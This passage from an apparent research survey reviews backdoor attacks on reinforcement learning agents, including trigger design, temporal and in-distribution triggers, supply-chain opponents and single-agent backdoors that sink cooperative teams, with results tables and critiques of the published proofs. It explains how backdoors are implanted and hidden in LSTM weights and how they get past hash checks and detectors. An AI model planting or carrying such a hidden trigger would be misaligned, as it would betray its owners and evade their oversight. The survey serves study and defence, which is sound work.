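The theorem offers little assurance about the Atari agents. It applies to a network with one hidden layer and continuous actions, whereas the Atari agents use convolutional networks and choose actions from a list. The proof also removes one input from the whole network, which is not the same as taking over one neuron. The bound is also loose, since with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy's return can exceed 100, yet d = 0.01 alone makes the bound 198.

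### Results in six Atari games

Each cell in the table gives the measured benign return ratio, the fall in return when the trigger appears, and the attack success rate, all in per cent.

| Game | TrojanentRL | InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100 / 100 / 97.2 | 100 / 100 / 99.3 |
| Breakout | 97.8 / 40.8 / 29.9 | 100 / 98.7 / 99.9 |
| Q*bert | 89.5 / 70.9 / 31.3 | 85.2 / 100 / 100 |
| Space Invaders | 98.0 / 77.9 / 23.5 | 100 / 73.4 / 100 |
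| Seaquest | 75.8 / 98.7 / 96.7 | 87.3 / 97.6 / 100 |
| Beam Rider | 91.3 / 92.2 / 100 | 94.4 / 75.6 / 100 |

InfrectroRL produced a⁺ almost every time, as its design would suggest. The policy's ordinary performance fell by about 15% in Q*bert and 13% in Seaquest. An owner might notice the drop by comparing the policy's score with the published one.

TrojanentRL was much less reliable. Its 29.9% success rate in Breakout is little better than choosing at random among the agent's four actions. Returns still fell considerably in the three games with low success rates, so the trigger disrupted play more than it controlled the agent's actions. In the same comparison, TrojDRL had similarly low success rates in those games, although Kiourti and colleagues had reported at least 99% in every game they tested. The low rates may therefore come from the shared training method or its reimplementation,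 not from the use of a buffer.

### Assumptions and safeguards

Each attack removes one requirement and adds another.

| Attack | What the attacker no longer needs | What the attacker needs instead | Most relevant safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAFFLE, CS-GBA | Access to training | Control over part of a dataset | Dataset provenance |
| UBA-ORL | A backdoor that is active right after training | The right to delete selected batches | Deleting all of a contributor's data together |
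| TrojanentRL | Direct access to the training machine | An owner who installs the component | Dependency checks |
| TrojanTO | The original training run | The finished weights and some trajectories | Weight hashes |
| InfrectroRL | Any data | The finished weights | Weight hashes |

Dataset provenance is a record of where data came from and who changed them. It works best when an attacker alters a copy of a known dataset, because comparison with the original reveals the changed records. It can't show that an original contribution was honest, but it lets the owner remove everything from a suspect source. Retraining on the same poisoned dataset would restore the backdoor, just as retraining with the same malicious buffer does.

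A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. Checking it against a trusted value would expose weights altered after release. However, Vyas and colleagues imagine an attacker who re-uploads an edited policy under a deceptively similar name. If the user takes the hash from the attacker's page, it will match the edited file.

Dependency checks have the same limitation. In the torchtriton incident, software installers chose a malicious public package over the intended one, and checking the download against the intended package's hash would have stopped this. The 2024 backdoor in the compression software XZ Utils came in official releases, so their hashes would have matched. Someone has to review the code to catch a malicious official release, but Vyas and colleagues note that developers seldom inspect components such as rollout buffers.

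## Triggers that look natural or unfold over time

TrojDRL's grey square never appears in the unmodified Atari games, so anyone who inspects a triggered agent's observations could notice it. An attacker can avoid this by using a trigger that the environment can produce, or one spread over several observations. A trigger can have either property, both or neither, which gives four kinds.

| | One observation | Several observations |
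|---|---|---|
| Cannot occur in ordinary operation | A grey square in the corner of an Atari screen | A grey square that appears, vanishes for two frames and appears again (an invented example) |
| Can occur in ordinary operation | Lava squares that form a cross in a grid world | A run of computing jobs whose sizes differ by chosen amounts |

A trigger shown repeatedly can still be complete in each observation. In their attack on data deletion, Wang and colleagues put the whole trigger in each triggered observation and compared showing it for ten steps in a row with showing it at every tenth step. Showing it at every tenth step increased the extra damage after deletion from 23 to 58 percentage points, but it also did more damage before deletion, so the backdoor was less well hidden.

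### Triggers the environment can produce

Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, call a trigger "in-distribution" if the environment can produce it in an observation, and "simple" otherwise. In Breakout, for example, an in-distribution trigger could be the ball reaching a chosen position at a chosen speed and in a chosen direction.

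Ashcraft and Karra implant the backdoor by multitask learning, in which one network learns two tasks at once. The agent typically trains on eight clean copies of the environment and two triggered copies in parallel. The triggered copies produce the trigger themselves and give a different reward, so the attacker doesn't have to intercept the agent's observations. They found that 10% to 20% triggered data often worked, which is hundreds of times TrojDRL's β of 0.025%.

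The first experiments used simple triggers in the Atari game Boxing and reversed the reward whenever the trigger was present. The agents averaged 52 points without the trigger and −60 or −66 with it. One of these triggers multiplied every number in the observation by ten and kept the remainder after division by 255. This change would probably confuse a clean agent too, but the paper gives no score for one.

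Ashcraft and Karra tested an in-distribution trigger in LavaWorld, where an agent must find the gap in a river of lava and reach a goal. They added a separate line of three lava squares. When this line forms a cross or a T with the river in the agent's view, the agent earns a reward only for stepping into the pattern. After 40 million frames of training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and walked to the lava pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

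A trigger can also look natural even if the environment could never produce it. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) used a missing tile in Breakout's wall as the trigger, and it got past a filter that had removed a plain white square. The game's rules never produce that particular gap, so the trigger isn't in-distribution by Ashcraft and Karra's definition, and an attacker would still have to edit the image.

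### What a natural trigger costs the attacker

A trigger that can occur naturally in the environment may appear when the attacker doesn't want it to. Suppose a clean agent has an average return of 100 units per episode, and each accidental activation lowers the return by 80. If the trigger occurs by chance in 5% of episodes, the average return falls by only 4 units, but 200 test episodes would contain about ten obvious failures. If it occurs in 0.1% of episodes, the average falls by 0.08 units, and the chance of seeing at least one failure in 200 tests is only 18%. Vyas and colleagues therefore require an in-distribution trigger to be extremely rare but possible to produce on purpose.

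In Ashcraft and Karra's third environment, Pursuit, four pursuers must surround a fleeing agent. The trigger occurs when a pursuer observes that it is one step away from completing the capture. They fine-tuned this pursuer to approach that position repeatedly without completing the capture. The trigger is common because nearly every successful chase passes through that position, so this backdoor would ruin ordinary play. They report the reward the pursuer earned for its triggered behaviour, but not its performance at the normal task.

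A natural trigger can also weaken the backdoor during training, because honest and poisoned rewards then conflict. The proofs for SleeperNets rule out this overlap, though Rathbun and colleagues tolerate it in practice if it is rare. The merging driver shows roughly how rare it must be. Let the attacker add the trigger at a share β of training steps, and let it occur naturally at a share n. SleeperNets makes merging right worth 1 and merging left worth 0 at the poisoned steps, while the honest values are −2 and 8. A network that can't tell the two cases apart learns from their weighted sum, so it prefers merging right only if

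β − 2n > 8n

or n < β/10. With β at 0.5%, the trigger must occur naturally in fewer than one step in 2,000. A larger reward for a⁺ would relax this limit.

Ashcraft and Karra avoid the conflict in LavaWorld by changing the reward every time the cross appears. The agent then learns to respond to every cross, including those that arise by chance after deployment. Both LavaWorld studies measured ordinary performance only in episodes without the cross, so they don't show how often chance crosses would trigger the backdoor.

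### A trigger the agent remembers

Yang and colleagues wanted the trigger to disappear before anything suspicious happened. Their agent, which crosses a grid with holes in it, observes only the 3 × 3 squares around it, so it needs a memory even for honest navigation. They used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which stores numbers called cell states and updates each of them at every step:

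c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t g_t

Here g_t is new content based on the current observation and the network's previous output. The gates f_t and i_t, both between 0 and 1, control how much old content to keep and how much new content to add. After 30 steps, about 74% of a stored value remains if f_t stays at 0.99, but only 4% remains if it stays at 0.9.

The agent was trained on both ordinary and triggered episodes. In a triggered episode, a coloured patch appeared for one step at a random time. The agent earned rewards for heading to the user's corner before the patch appeared and to the attacker's corner afterwards. On 17 × 17 grids with 30 holes, it reached the user's corner in 94.8% of trials without the trigger, compared with 96.3% for a clean agent. After a one-step trigger, it reached the attacker's corner in 93.4% of trials. On a small grid with many holes, that rate fell to 54.9%, perhaps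 because the agent's memory had too little time to settle.

Yang and colleagues then recorded the memory of a clean and a backdoored agent over 350 runs each. In the backdoored agent, some cells shifted when the trigger appeared and stayed shifted, a pattern the researchers never observed in the clean agent. Changing such cells by hand switched the agent's destination but didn't affect its ability to avoid holes.

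On a large empty grid, the same cells drifted out of their normal range between steps 23 and 30, which explains why the agent accidentally went to the attacker's corner. In the opposite failure, a triggered agent lost the stored signal around step 20. A backdoor can therefore activate accidentally even if its trigger never occurs naturally, because an unfamiliar sequence of ordinary observations may leave the memory in the same state as the trigger would. An attacker could penalise false activations during training, but Yang and colleagues expect the agent would then miss more real triggers.

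### Triggers that no single observation contains

Suppose a driving agent measures the gap to the car ahead once a second, and its backdoor activates when the gap grows by more than 6 metres from one reading to the next.

| Previous gap | Current gap | Triggered? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 30 m | No |
| 38 m | 38 m | No |
| 30 m | 38 m | Yes |

A check of single readings can catch the last row only by rejecting 30 or 38, and either choice would also reject one of the other rows, which are ordinary traffic. Comparing neighbouring readings would easily reveal the trigger, but the tester has to know which comparison to make.

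In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) call triggers that unfold over a sequence of steps temporally extended, and treat a patch in one image as a sequence of length one. The sequence can be an opponent's moves or another car's manoeuvres, the latter as in *Don't Watch Me* (2022) and *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025).

*A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines the trigger as a logical formula over several consecutive readings. The formula uses "and", "or" and "if–then–else" to combine conditions that each compare two readings, such as a requirement that their difference lie in a certain range. The agent in the study assigns computing jobs to ten virtual machines in a cloud service, so an attacker can deliver the trigger just by submitting suitable jobs as a customer.

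During training, the attacker alters some runs of jobs to satisfy the formula. Starting at the end of each altered run, the attacker replaces the reward r, which lies between 0 and 1, with 1 − r for a set number of steps, so better assignments earn lower rewards. In the main tests, the triggers took four to six jobs and the attacks lasted three to seven steps, after which performance soon recovered.

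The average attack success rate was 97.5%, and the backdoored agents kept 97.8% of normal performance. An attack counted as successful if performance fell after the trigger. The backdoored agents were not compared with a clean agent given the same jobs, so the jobs themselves might have caused some of the drop.

One of the triggers requires, among other things, a job that is 90 to 100 units larger than the one before. Job sizes in the experiment follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. If the formula refers to these sizes, all four jobs can look unremarkable individually, which hides the trigger well from single-step checks. The whole pattern would arise by chance only about once in a hundred million runs of four jobs, too rarely for accidental activation to be a concern. However, a simple monitor of job-to-job differences would flag the trigger, because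 an increase of more than 90 occurs by chance in only about one in 1,400 pairs of consecutive jobs.

### Searching for a better trigger

Attackers can also search for a trigger instead of choosing one by hand. *TooBadRL* does this for agents that observe a list of numbers, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds. The trigger sets one of these numbers to a fixed value.

1. The agent first trains without interference. Poisoning starts when a statistical test finds that its return has stopped improving.
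2. The attacker estimates how much each number contributes to the policy's output, averaged over many combinations of the other numbers. This measure, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. The attacker picks the number with the largest average effect.
3. The attacker searches the permitted range of that number, p, for the value

v* = argmax_v π(a⁺ | s with p set to v)

where s is a typical state. With continuous actions, the search instead minimises the squared distance between the policy's action and a⁺. The attacker then trains the agent on triggered states, rewards a⁺ and sometimes forces the agent to take it.

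The timing matters because poisoning a simulated hopping robot from the start kept its ordinary performance near zero throughout training. The table shows the effect of the third step alone. Its values are the harmonic mean of the attack success rate and normalised ordinary performance, in per cent, for PPO agents.

| Task | Searched value | Best simple choice | Maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.9 | 89.3 (median) | 68.7 |
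| BipedalWalker | 98.0 | 73.8 (median) | 52.7 |
| Pendulum | 97.1 | 90.4 (midpoint) | 69.2 |
| Hopper | 98.3 | 73.3 (midpoint) | 41.0 |

The search thus adds 7 to 25 points over the best simple choice. TooBadRL's advantage over other complete attacks is less consistent. Averaged over three learning algorithms, it had the highest score on all nine tasks, but its lead ranged from 0.2 points on Pendulum to 21 on Hopper. With PPO alone, it led on five of the nine. Its PPO score on Acrobot was 94.6 in that comparison but 99.9 in the table above, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

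The search looks for a trigger value that already pushes an unpoisoned policy towards a⁺. This makes the backdoor easier to learn, but it conflicts with Kiourti and colleagues' condition that the trigger should make little difference to a clean agent. Some of the measured success may therefore reflect the policy's ordinary sensitivity to that value, and none of the paper's three measures separates this from the effect of the backdoor.

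A trigger found by search also has to be fairly exact. Random noise of up to 0.05 in the value during the search lowered the scores to between 83 and 86, and noise of up to 0.10 brought several close to 20 or below. This matters more to an attacker who must produce the value through a real sensor than to one who can edit the agent's input directly.

### What the victim's network must remember

An agent needs no memory to respond to a trigger contained in a single observation if it has to respond only while the trigger is visible. Ashcraft and Karra's LavaWorld agent had no recurrent network to carry information from one step to the next, but it could presumably keep the cross in view while walking towards it.

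The two-reading trigger can't work on a policy that receives only the current gap. Its input is 38 metres whether the previous gap was 30 or 38, so it must respond in the same way. The agent needs either a recurrent network or an input that includes recent observations, such as the last few frames of an Atari game. In the second case, the whole trigger must fit within those observations.

Chen and colleagues point out that the policy doesn't need to store its history if the current state shows whether the trigger sequence has taken place. For example, an opponent might end up in an unusual posture after making the trigger moves.

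If a backdoor stays active after its trigger disappears, but only for a set number of steps, the agent must both remember the trigger and track how many steps have passed. Yu and colleagues generally limited both the trigger and the attack to ten steps because LSTMs have trouble with longer histories, although they extended one attack to 42 steps. Language-model agents have less difficulty because a trigger made of ordinary text usually stays in their context.

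An owner could block many of these backdoors by giving the agent no memory, but this would often impair the agent's normal work, as with Yang and colleagues' grid agent.

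## Backdoors among competing and cooperating agents

Like a customer who submits computing jobs, another agent in the same environment can trigger a backdoor without tampering with the victim's inputs. Each agent observes the others' moves, so a few legal moves can serve as the trigger. For instance, a backdoored car might merge right when a driver in the next lane brakes twice in quick succession.

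The attacker can only use triggers that their own agent can perform and that the victim can observe. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an adversary who can drive a car in front of another car's camera but can't make a landmark disappear.

### Training a policy to lose

BackdooRL targets games between two players. The attacker is a developer who trains the victim's policy and supplies it to a user. The user can inspect the program for suspicious code but can't interpret the network's weights. The attack has four steps:

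1. The attacker trains a policy to lose quickly. With the opponent's policy fixed, the game becomes an ordinary single-agent task, and the new policy maximises the sum of γ^t (c − r_t). The minus sign reverses the game's reward r_t, and the negative constant c penalises every extra step.
2. The attacker obtains a second policy that plays to win.
3. A simple program combines the two. It plays to win until the opponent shows the trigger and then switches to the losing policy. The attacker records many games, some with the trigger and some without.
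4. The attacker trains a single LSTM network to copy the recorded actions. The recordings don't include the program's switch, so the network has to recognise the trigger from its observations and remember it.

The program from step 3 would already work as a backdoor, but a user who read its code would find the switch. Copying the program's behaviour into a network hides the switch in the weights.

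The victim has to lose quickly because an LSTM's memory of the trigger fades. An agent that stands still often loses slowly. In a race between two four-legged robots, for example, a motionless robot blocks its opponent's path. Wang and colleagues compared their losing policy with an agent that takes no action.

| Contest | Steps to lose, trained policy | Steps to lose, passive agent | Reduction |
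|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged robots) | 223 | 266 | 15.9% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 54 | 110 | 51.3% |
| You Shall Not Pass (humanoids) | 63 | 72 | 12.2% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 40 | 61 | 33.9% |

In Run to Goal, two robots face each other and each tries to reach the finish line behind the other. You Shall Not Pass, which Gleave and colleagues used for their adversarial policies, pits a runner against a blocker. In all four contests, the trigger was the opponent standing still briefly, usually at the start.

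### How strong the BackdooRL results are

The table gives the victim's wins, ties and losses in per cent, over 1,000 games per contest.

| Contest | Two normal agents | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged robots) | 51.0 / 3.0 / 46.0 | 49.9 / 5.1 / 45.0 | 23.8 / 2.4 / 73.8 |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4 / 1.4 / 51.2 | 47.1 / 0.7 / 52.2 | 9.9 / 69.3 / 20.8 |
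| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5 / 0 / 50.5 | 49.9 / 0 / 50.1 | 17.0 / 0 / 83.0 |
| Sumo | 35.5 / 34.4 / 30.1 | 28.1 / 42.2 / 29.7 | 10.9 / 54.7 / 34.4 |

The trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. A normal agent wins about half of its games or fewer, so the victim lost 52% to 79% of the wins it would otherwise have had.

Making the victim win less often doesn't always make the attacker win more often. Wang and colleagues write that the victim's loss rate rose by 4% to 33%, but in the humanoid race it fell from 52.2% without the trigger to 20.8% with it. Most of the games with the trigger ended in a tie, so the attacker's robot often failed to reach its own finish line too.

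The experiment also lacks the control that Kiourti and colleagues' condition requires, in which a clean victim faces an opponent that shows the trigger. In a race, a motionless opponent should help a clean runner, in which case the table understates the backdoor's effect. But an opponent's odd behaviour can also disrupt a clean agent, as Gleave and colleagues' blocker did. The 69% tie rate in the humanoid race can't be interpreted without this control.

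The backdoor had little effect on ordinary play in three contests, but in Sumo the victim won 28.1% of games without the trigger, compared with 35.5% for a normal agent. Over 1,000 games, that difference is too large to be due to chance.

A longer trigger worked better but was easier to notice. In the game You Shall Not Pass, the victim won 27.8% of games after the opponent stood still for 5 steps and none after 30 steps or more. The losing policy lasts 63 steps on average, so a 100-step trigger would be longer than most triggered games. Other poses, such as a bent left arm, also worked as triggers.

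BackdooRL needed much more poisoned data than TrojDRL. In the four-legged race, the victim still won 44.2% of triggered games at β = 10% and 26.0% at β = 40%, where β is presumably the share of recorded games that contain the trigger. The attacker can easily supply this much poisoned data because it produces all the training data. But an attacker with that much control could implant almost any backdoor, so BackdooRL is mainly evidence about how easy a trigger can be to deliver rather than how easy the backdoor is to implant.

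### A supplied opponent that rewards mistakes

In the supply-chain attack by Liu and colleagues, the attacker does not need to control training. Game-playing agents often train against published policies, and the attacker supplies one of these. The supplied policy receives only its own observations and rewards and makes only legal moves.

The supplied agent has a policy that plays to win, a policy that plays to lose, and a network that infers the victim's last action from changes on the screen. In the games Liu and colleagues tested, this network was more than 99.5% accurate. During the victim's training, the supplied agent works as follows:

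1. It normally plays to win. At random moments it shows the trigger, which is four steps without any action.
2. It then checks whether the victim responds with the target sequence, such as four steps without action.
3. If the victim does, the supplied agent deliberately loses until it has given away a set amount of reward. Otherwise it goes back to playing to win.

In Pong, the losing policy avoids the ball. In Boxing, it moves its head into the victim's fist, and in Surround, where players must avoid walls, it steers into the nearest one. The attacker trains this policy against opponents that try not to take advantage of it, so that it can lose to almost any opponent.

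The victim learns the backdoor because complying earns it more reward during training. Suppose that the victim loses 1 unit of reward by standing idle for four steps, and that the supplied agent then lets it gain B units. At γ = 0.99, that gain is worth γ⁴B, or about 0.96B, when the victim begins to comply, so complying is better if B is above about 1.04. Checking the rewards would not reveal the backdoor, because the victim really does score those points. As with Daze, the attacker rewards the response only during training. After deployment, an opponent who knows the trigger can exploit the idle victim without giving up any points in return.

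The opponent can also choose when to show the trigger. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to show it when the opponent would gain the most, with a penalty for each use. The table gives results for victims trained with PPO. "Trigger success" is how often a randomly timed trigger produces the whole target sequence. The last two columns give the victim's return when the opponent uses 10% or 30% of its steps for the trigger.

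| Game | Network | Trigger success | Return, no trigger | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Convolutional | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong | LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | Convolutional | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing | LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround | Convolutional | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Surround | LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

The headline figures, a success rate above 90% and a fall in return of more than 80%, describe the most favourable conditions. In half of these cases, the trigger worked less than half the time. LSTM victims were more vulnerable in every game, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM's better ability to learn long-term dependencies. That ability matters because the victim has to connect its four actions with a gift that comes only afterwards.

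Unlike the BackdooRL study, this one tests a clean victim as a control. A clean Pong agent scored 18.9 without the trigger and 19.4 when its opponent spent 30% of its steps on the trigger. The idle opponent slightly helped the clean agent, so the losses in Pong must come from the backdoor.

The claim that the attack is hard to notice is weaker. The backdoored agent scored 15.3, compared with 18.9 for the same clean agent, a benign return ratio of 81%. In a two-player task with continuous actions, the ordinary return fell from −24.4 to −42.7. Liu and colleagues say the victim's training statistics can't be distinguished from those of clean training, and they show similar training curves for a Pong agent with an LSTM at a 3% trigger probability. Their comparison across all three games uses a weaker attack, with a 1% trigger probability. Even with this weaker attack, the average game of Surround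 grew from 1,241 to 1,837 steps.

The attacker also influences more of the training than the 3% trigger probability behind the table suggests. In the published algorithm, that probability is the chance at each step that the supplied agent starts a four-step trigger, so the trigger itself would take up about a tenth of the steps in which the agent isn't deliberately losing.

The timing of the triggers during training also matters. When Liu and colleagues let a learning algorithm choose when the triggers appeared, the victim complied more than 80% of the time during training but only 12% to 26% of the time in tests with Pong. The algorithm had chosen moments when standing idle did no harm, so the victim never learned to stand idle when doing so was harmful.

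The simplest way to expose this attack may be to read the supplied agent's code, because the agent has to keep count of its rewards and switch between policies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this goes slightly beyond what an ordinary network can do. In BackdooRL, the developer hides this kind of switch by copying it into an LSTM, and an attacker might be able to do the same here.

### How one member can sink a team

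Agents in a cooperative team usually share a reward, so one agent's bad action lowers the reward for all of them. The loss can be greater than what that agent contributes, because its teammates have learned to rely on it.

Suppose two cars share a reward. The first opens a gap, and the second must commit to merging before it can observe whether the gap is there. They receive 10 units for a smooth merge, −20 for a collision and 0 if the second car waits. The gap was always there in training, so the second car learned to merge. If a trigger makes the first car close the gap, the cars collide and their reward falls by 30 units, from 10 to −20. It would have fallen by only 10 if the second car had waited. The other 20 units are lost because the second car, whose policy was not tampered with, still merges as it learned to.

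Many cooperative learning algorithms train the agents together but let each act alone. Value decomposition makes this possible by building the team's action value from separate values for each agent. In an algorithm called VDN, the team value is a sum:

Q_team = Q₁(s₁, a₁) + Q₂(s₂, a₂) + … + Q_n(s_n, a_n)

Here s_i is what agent i has observed so far. A related algorithm, QMIX, allows more complicated combinations as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. In both algorithms, the best joint action consists of each agent's own best action, so the agents don't need to communicate after deployment, but each agent's choice relies on the others also taking their best actions.

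The shared reward also creates a problem for the attacker during training. VDN adjusts every agent's value by the same prediction error, so if the attacker raises the team's reward when one agent takes a bad action, the teammates also receive credit for whatever they did at that step. This can degrade their normal behaviour, so the attacker needs a way to direct the poisoned reward to the intended agent.

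In the cooperative version of the supply-chain attack, the supplied agent is a teammate that lowers the victim's reward when the victim fails to perform the target sequence after a trigger. In a four-player version of Pong with a 3% trigger probability, the attack cut the victim's return from 10.0 without the trigger to 3.3 when the teammate spent 30% of its steps on the trigger. A clean victim's return also fell, from 12.1 to 10.4, because an idle teammate is a handicap even without a backdoor. A teammate that punishes its partner is easier to notice than an opponent that sometimes loses, although Liu and colleagues argue that imperfect cooperation is normal.

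### From the whole team to a single member

The first attacks on cooperative teams put a backdoor in every agent. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes MARNet (Chen, Zheng and Gong, 2022) as an attack of this kind. MARNet has separate parts for designing the trigger, poisoning the actions and altering the rewards. The trigger can be either a pattern added to the map or something that occurs naturally in the environment. A previously trained expert model helps choose what the poisoned agents do, and the attacker alters the team's reward to encourage their worst actions. Every agent that observes the trigger then misbehaves at once.

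One4All, which Zheng, Li and colleagues published in 2023, needs a backdoor in only one agent. Yu and colleagues summarise its two variants, SNPA and TAPA, as covertly manipulating that agent's observations or reward function. The trigger is a distance condition that, when met, causes the agent to take a set action that makes the team fail. Another agent could activate such a trigger by moving to the right distance, without tampering with the victim's sensors.

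In many teams, however, an agent can't always observe the others. Chen, Qiu and Zhang (2026), in *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems*, study an attacker who controls one agent and uses its actions as the trigger. An earlier version, *Backdoor Attacks On Multiagent Collaborative Systems*, trains a separate trigger policy. The policy learns from an extra reward that measures how much the attacker's agent changes what the others observe, so that it can trigger them as rarely as possible.

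BLAST puts the backdoor in one agent on a team and uses an enemy's movements as the trigger. Fang and colleagues tested it mainly in battles from the computer game StarCraft, where learned policies control one army. The attacker moves an enemy unit through a pattern of four or five positions relative to the backdoored agent. The agent then misbehaves for a fixed 20 or 40 steps.

To implant the backdoor, the attacker takes a trained team, freezes the other members and retrains one agent. Because the others no longer learn, the altered reward can't spoil their policies. During the attack period, this reward is

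r = (1 − λ) r_fail + λ r_dev

The first part, r_fail, grows as the teammates' next observations come closer to a "failure observation", which the attacker takes from the recorded step with the lowest team reward. The second part, r_dev, counts how many teammates change their next action because of the backdoored agent's action. To calculate r_dev, the attacker runs the step once with the agent's normal action, rewinds the simulator and runs it again with the new action.

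The table gives win rates in per cent for teams trained with VDN, QMIX and MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. The attacker poisoned 5% of training episodes in the first two battles and 2% in the third.

| Team | Clean team | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 agents | 95.6 / 96.8 / 97.5 | 93.7 / 93.5 / 91.6 | 3.1 / 4.6 / 18.4 |
| 3 agents | 97.4 / 98.3 / 97.5 | 95.5 / 95.2 / 94.1 | 0 / 0 / 13.2 |
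| 5 agents | 95.1 / 95.9 / 97.9 | 93.6 / 92.8 / 90.8 | 4.3 / 1.9 / 16.7 |

Fang and colleagues define attack success as the relative drop in win rate, not how often the agent takes a particular action, so their highest figure of 100% means the team lost every battle. Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) had reached 91.6% on VDN and QMIX with an earlier version of the attack, described in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

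In recordings of the battles, one agent causes the defeat by leaving the main fight while staying within sight of its teammates. Some of them follow it into bad positions, and the team stops concentrating its fire on one enemy at a time. In a second environment, where eight agents hunt moving targets, most of the agents recovered slowly after the attack period because they were still in the wrong places.

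The eight-agent result is the most convincing evidence that the backdoored agent misleads the others, because in a team of three, losing one fighter could be enough to lose an even battle. But Fang and colleagues don't report results for a team in which one member simply leaves the fight, so it's unclear how much of the damage comes from misleading the others. They also don't report how a clean team copes with an enemy that makes the trigger movements.

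In tests of the reward with VDN, using only r_dev, which rewards making teammates change their next action, lowered the win rate by 16.4%. Using only r_fail, which rewards steering them towards a losing position, lowered it by 84.4%, and weighting the two equally lowered it by 96.7%. Changing teammates' actions is evidently not enough, and matters less than steering them towards a losing position, because a changed action isn't necessarily a bad one.

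Fang and colleagues say that the attacker needs to modify some of the training data, but their method also requires access to every teammate's policy and to a simulator that the attacker can rewind. An attacker who contributes an agent to a shared system may have both, but one who can only supply recorded data would not.

An attacker who still controls a team member after deployment may not need a backdoor. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) trains a hostile agent to mislead untampered teammates and demonstrates the attack on real robot swarms. BLAST takes the idea of one-way influence from this paper. A backdoor is useful when the agent must pass tests before deployment or when someone else will run it.

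### A trigger split among agents

Agents can also cooperate in learning without acting in the same environment. Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024) study a decentralised system of this kind in *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*. Each agent trains on its own copy of a task and shares its policy with the others. The agents average the policies' action probabilities and continue training from the result.

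Averaging can spread a backdoor even when most participants are honest. Suppose two of ten agents always choose a⁺ in triggered states and the others never do. After one round, the averaged policy chooses a⁺ with probability 0.2. If the honest agents never encounter the trigger while training locally, they keep this probability, and the next round gives (2 + 8 × 0.2)/10 = 0.36. After ten rounds the probability is about 0.89.

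A complete backdoor in one shared policy might attract attention, so Gao and colleagues' attack, Co-Trojan, divides it into parts. The attack first finds the directions in which ordinary states vary most and excludes them. It then divides the remaining directions among the N agents and gives each agent a partial trigger f_i. The complete trigger is the average of the parts, f = (f₁ + … + f_N)/N. In their illustration, each of two attackers learns about half of an obstacle in a maze. Neither half blocks the shortest path, but an honest agent that learns from both attackers avoids that path.

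The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- Ordinary states stay within a limited range in the directions that the trigger uses.
- The trigger changes the state only in those directions, and the average size of a triggered state is at most B.
- The policy's action probabilities change by at most L times the change in the state.

Gao and colleagues then prove that

‖π(s + f) − (1/N) Σ_i π(s + f_i)‖ ≤ 2LB

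The first term is the intended response to the complete trigger, and the second is the average of the responses to its parts. The researchers conclude that splitting the trigger reproduces the intended backdoor accurately.

The bound is too loose to support that conclusion. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, which cannot exceed 2. If the complete trigger changes the policy from never choosing a⁺ to always choosing it, the distance between those two responses is 2, so L times the size of the trigger must be at least 2. The proof treats the trigger's size as at most B, so LB is at least 2 and the bound is at least 4, which even a policy without a backdoor would satisfy.

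Accuracy and stealth also conflict. If each agent's policy behaves almost normally when it observes its own part of the trigger, the average of those responses is also almost normal, so it can't be close to a policy that always chooses a⁺. For the attack to work with harmless parts, the network must respond to the complete trigger in a way that the responses to the parts don't predict, and the theorem doesn't show that it will.

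In experiments on Breakout and Seaquest, the triggered agents scored far below their ordinary level, and the drop was similar to TrojDRL's for both targeted and untargeted attacks. Gao and colleagues split the trigger so that detectors would find the partial backdoors harder to identify, but they compare only scores and don't test this against a detector.

Agents that learn together are also vulnerable to ordinary poisoning, which needs no hidden trigger. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* proves that, in a class of games with a single equilibrium, falsifying one agent's rewards can keep the whole group from reaching it.

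### Access, damage and who would notice

The competitive attacks deliver their triggers through an opponent's moves. In the cooperative attacks, the trigger can come from an enemy, a teammate or an altered observation.

| Attack | Setting | Access during training | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdooRL | Competitive | Full control | Opponent stands still | Win rate falls by 17–37 points |
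| Liu and colleagues | Mainly competitive | Supplies one agent | Opponent or teammate stays idle | Return falls by 35–92% (PPO, two players, 30% trigger steps) |
| MARNet | Cooperative | Observations, actions and rewards | Pattern in what agents observe | Affected agents take their worst actions |
| One4All | Cooperative | One agent's observations or rewards | Distance condition | One agent makes the team fail |
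| BLAST | Cooperative | Retrains one agent in a simulator | Enemy's movements | Win rate falls to 0–18% |
| Co-Trojan | Shared learning | Several participants' policies | Complete pattern in the observation | Scores fall about as far as with TrojDRL |

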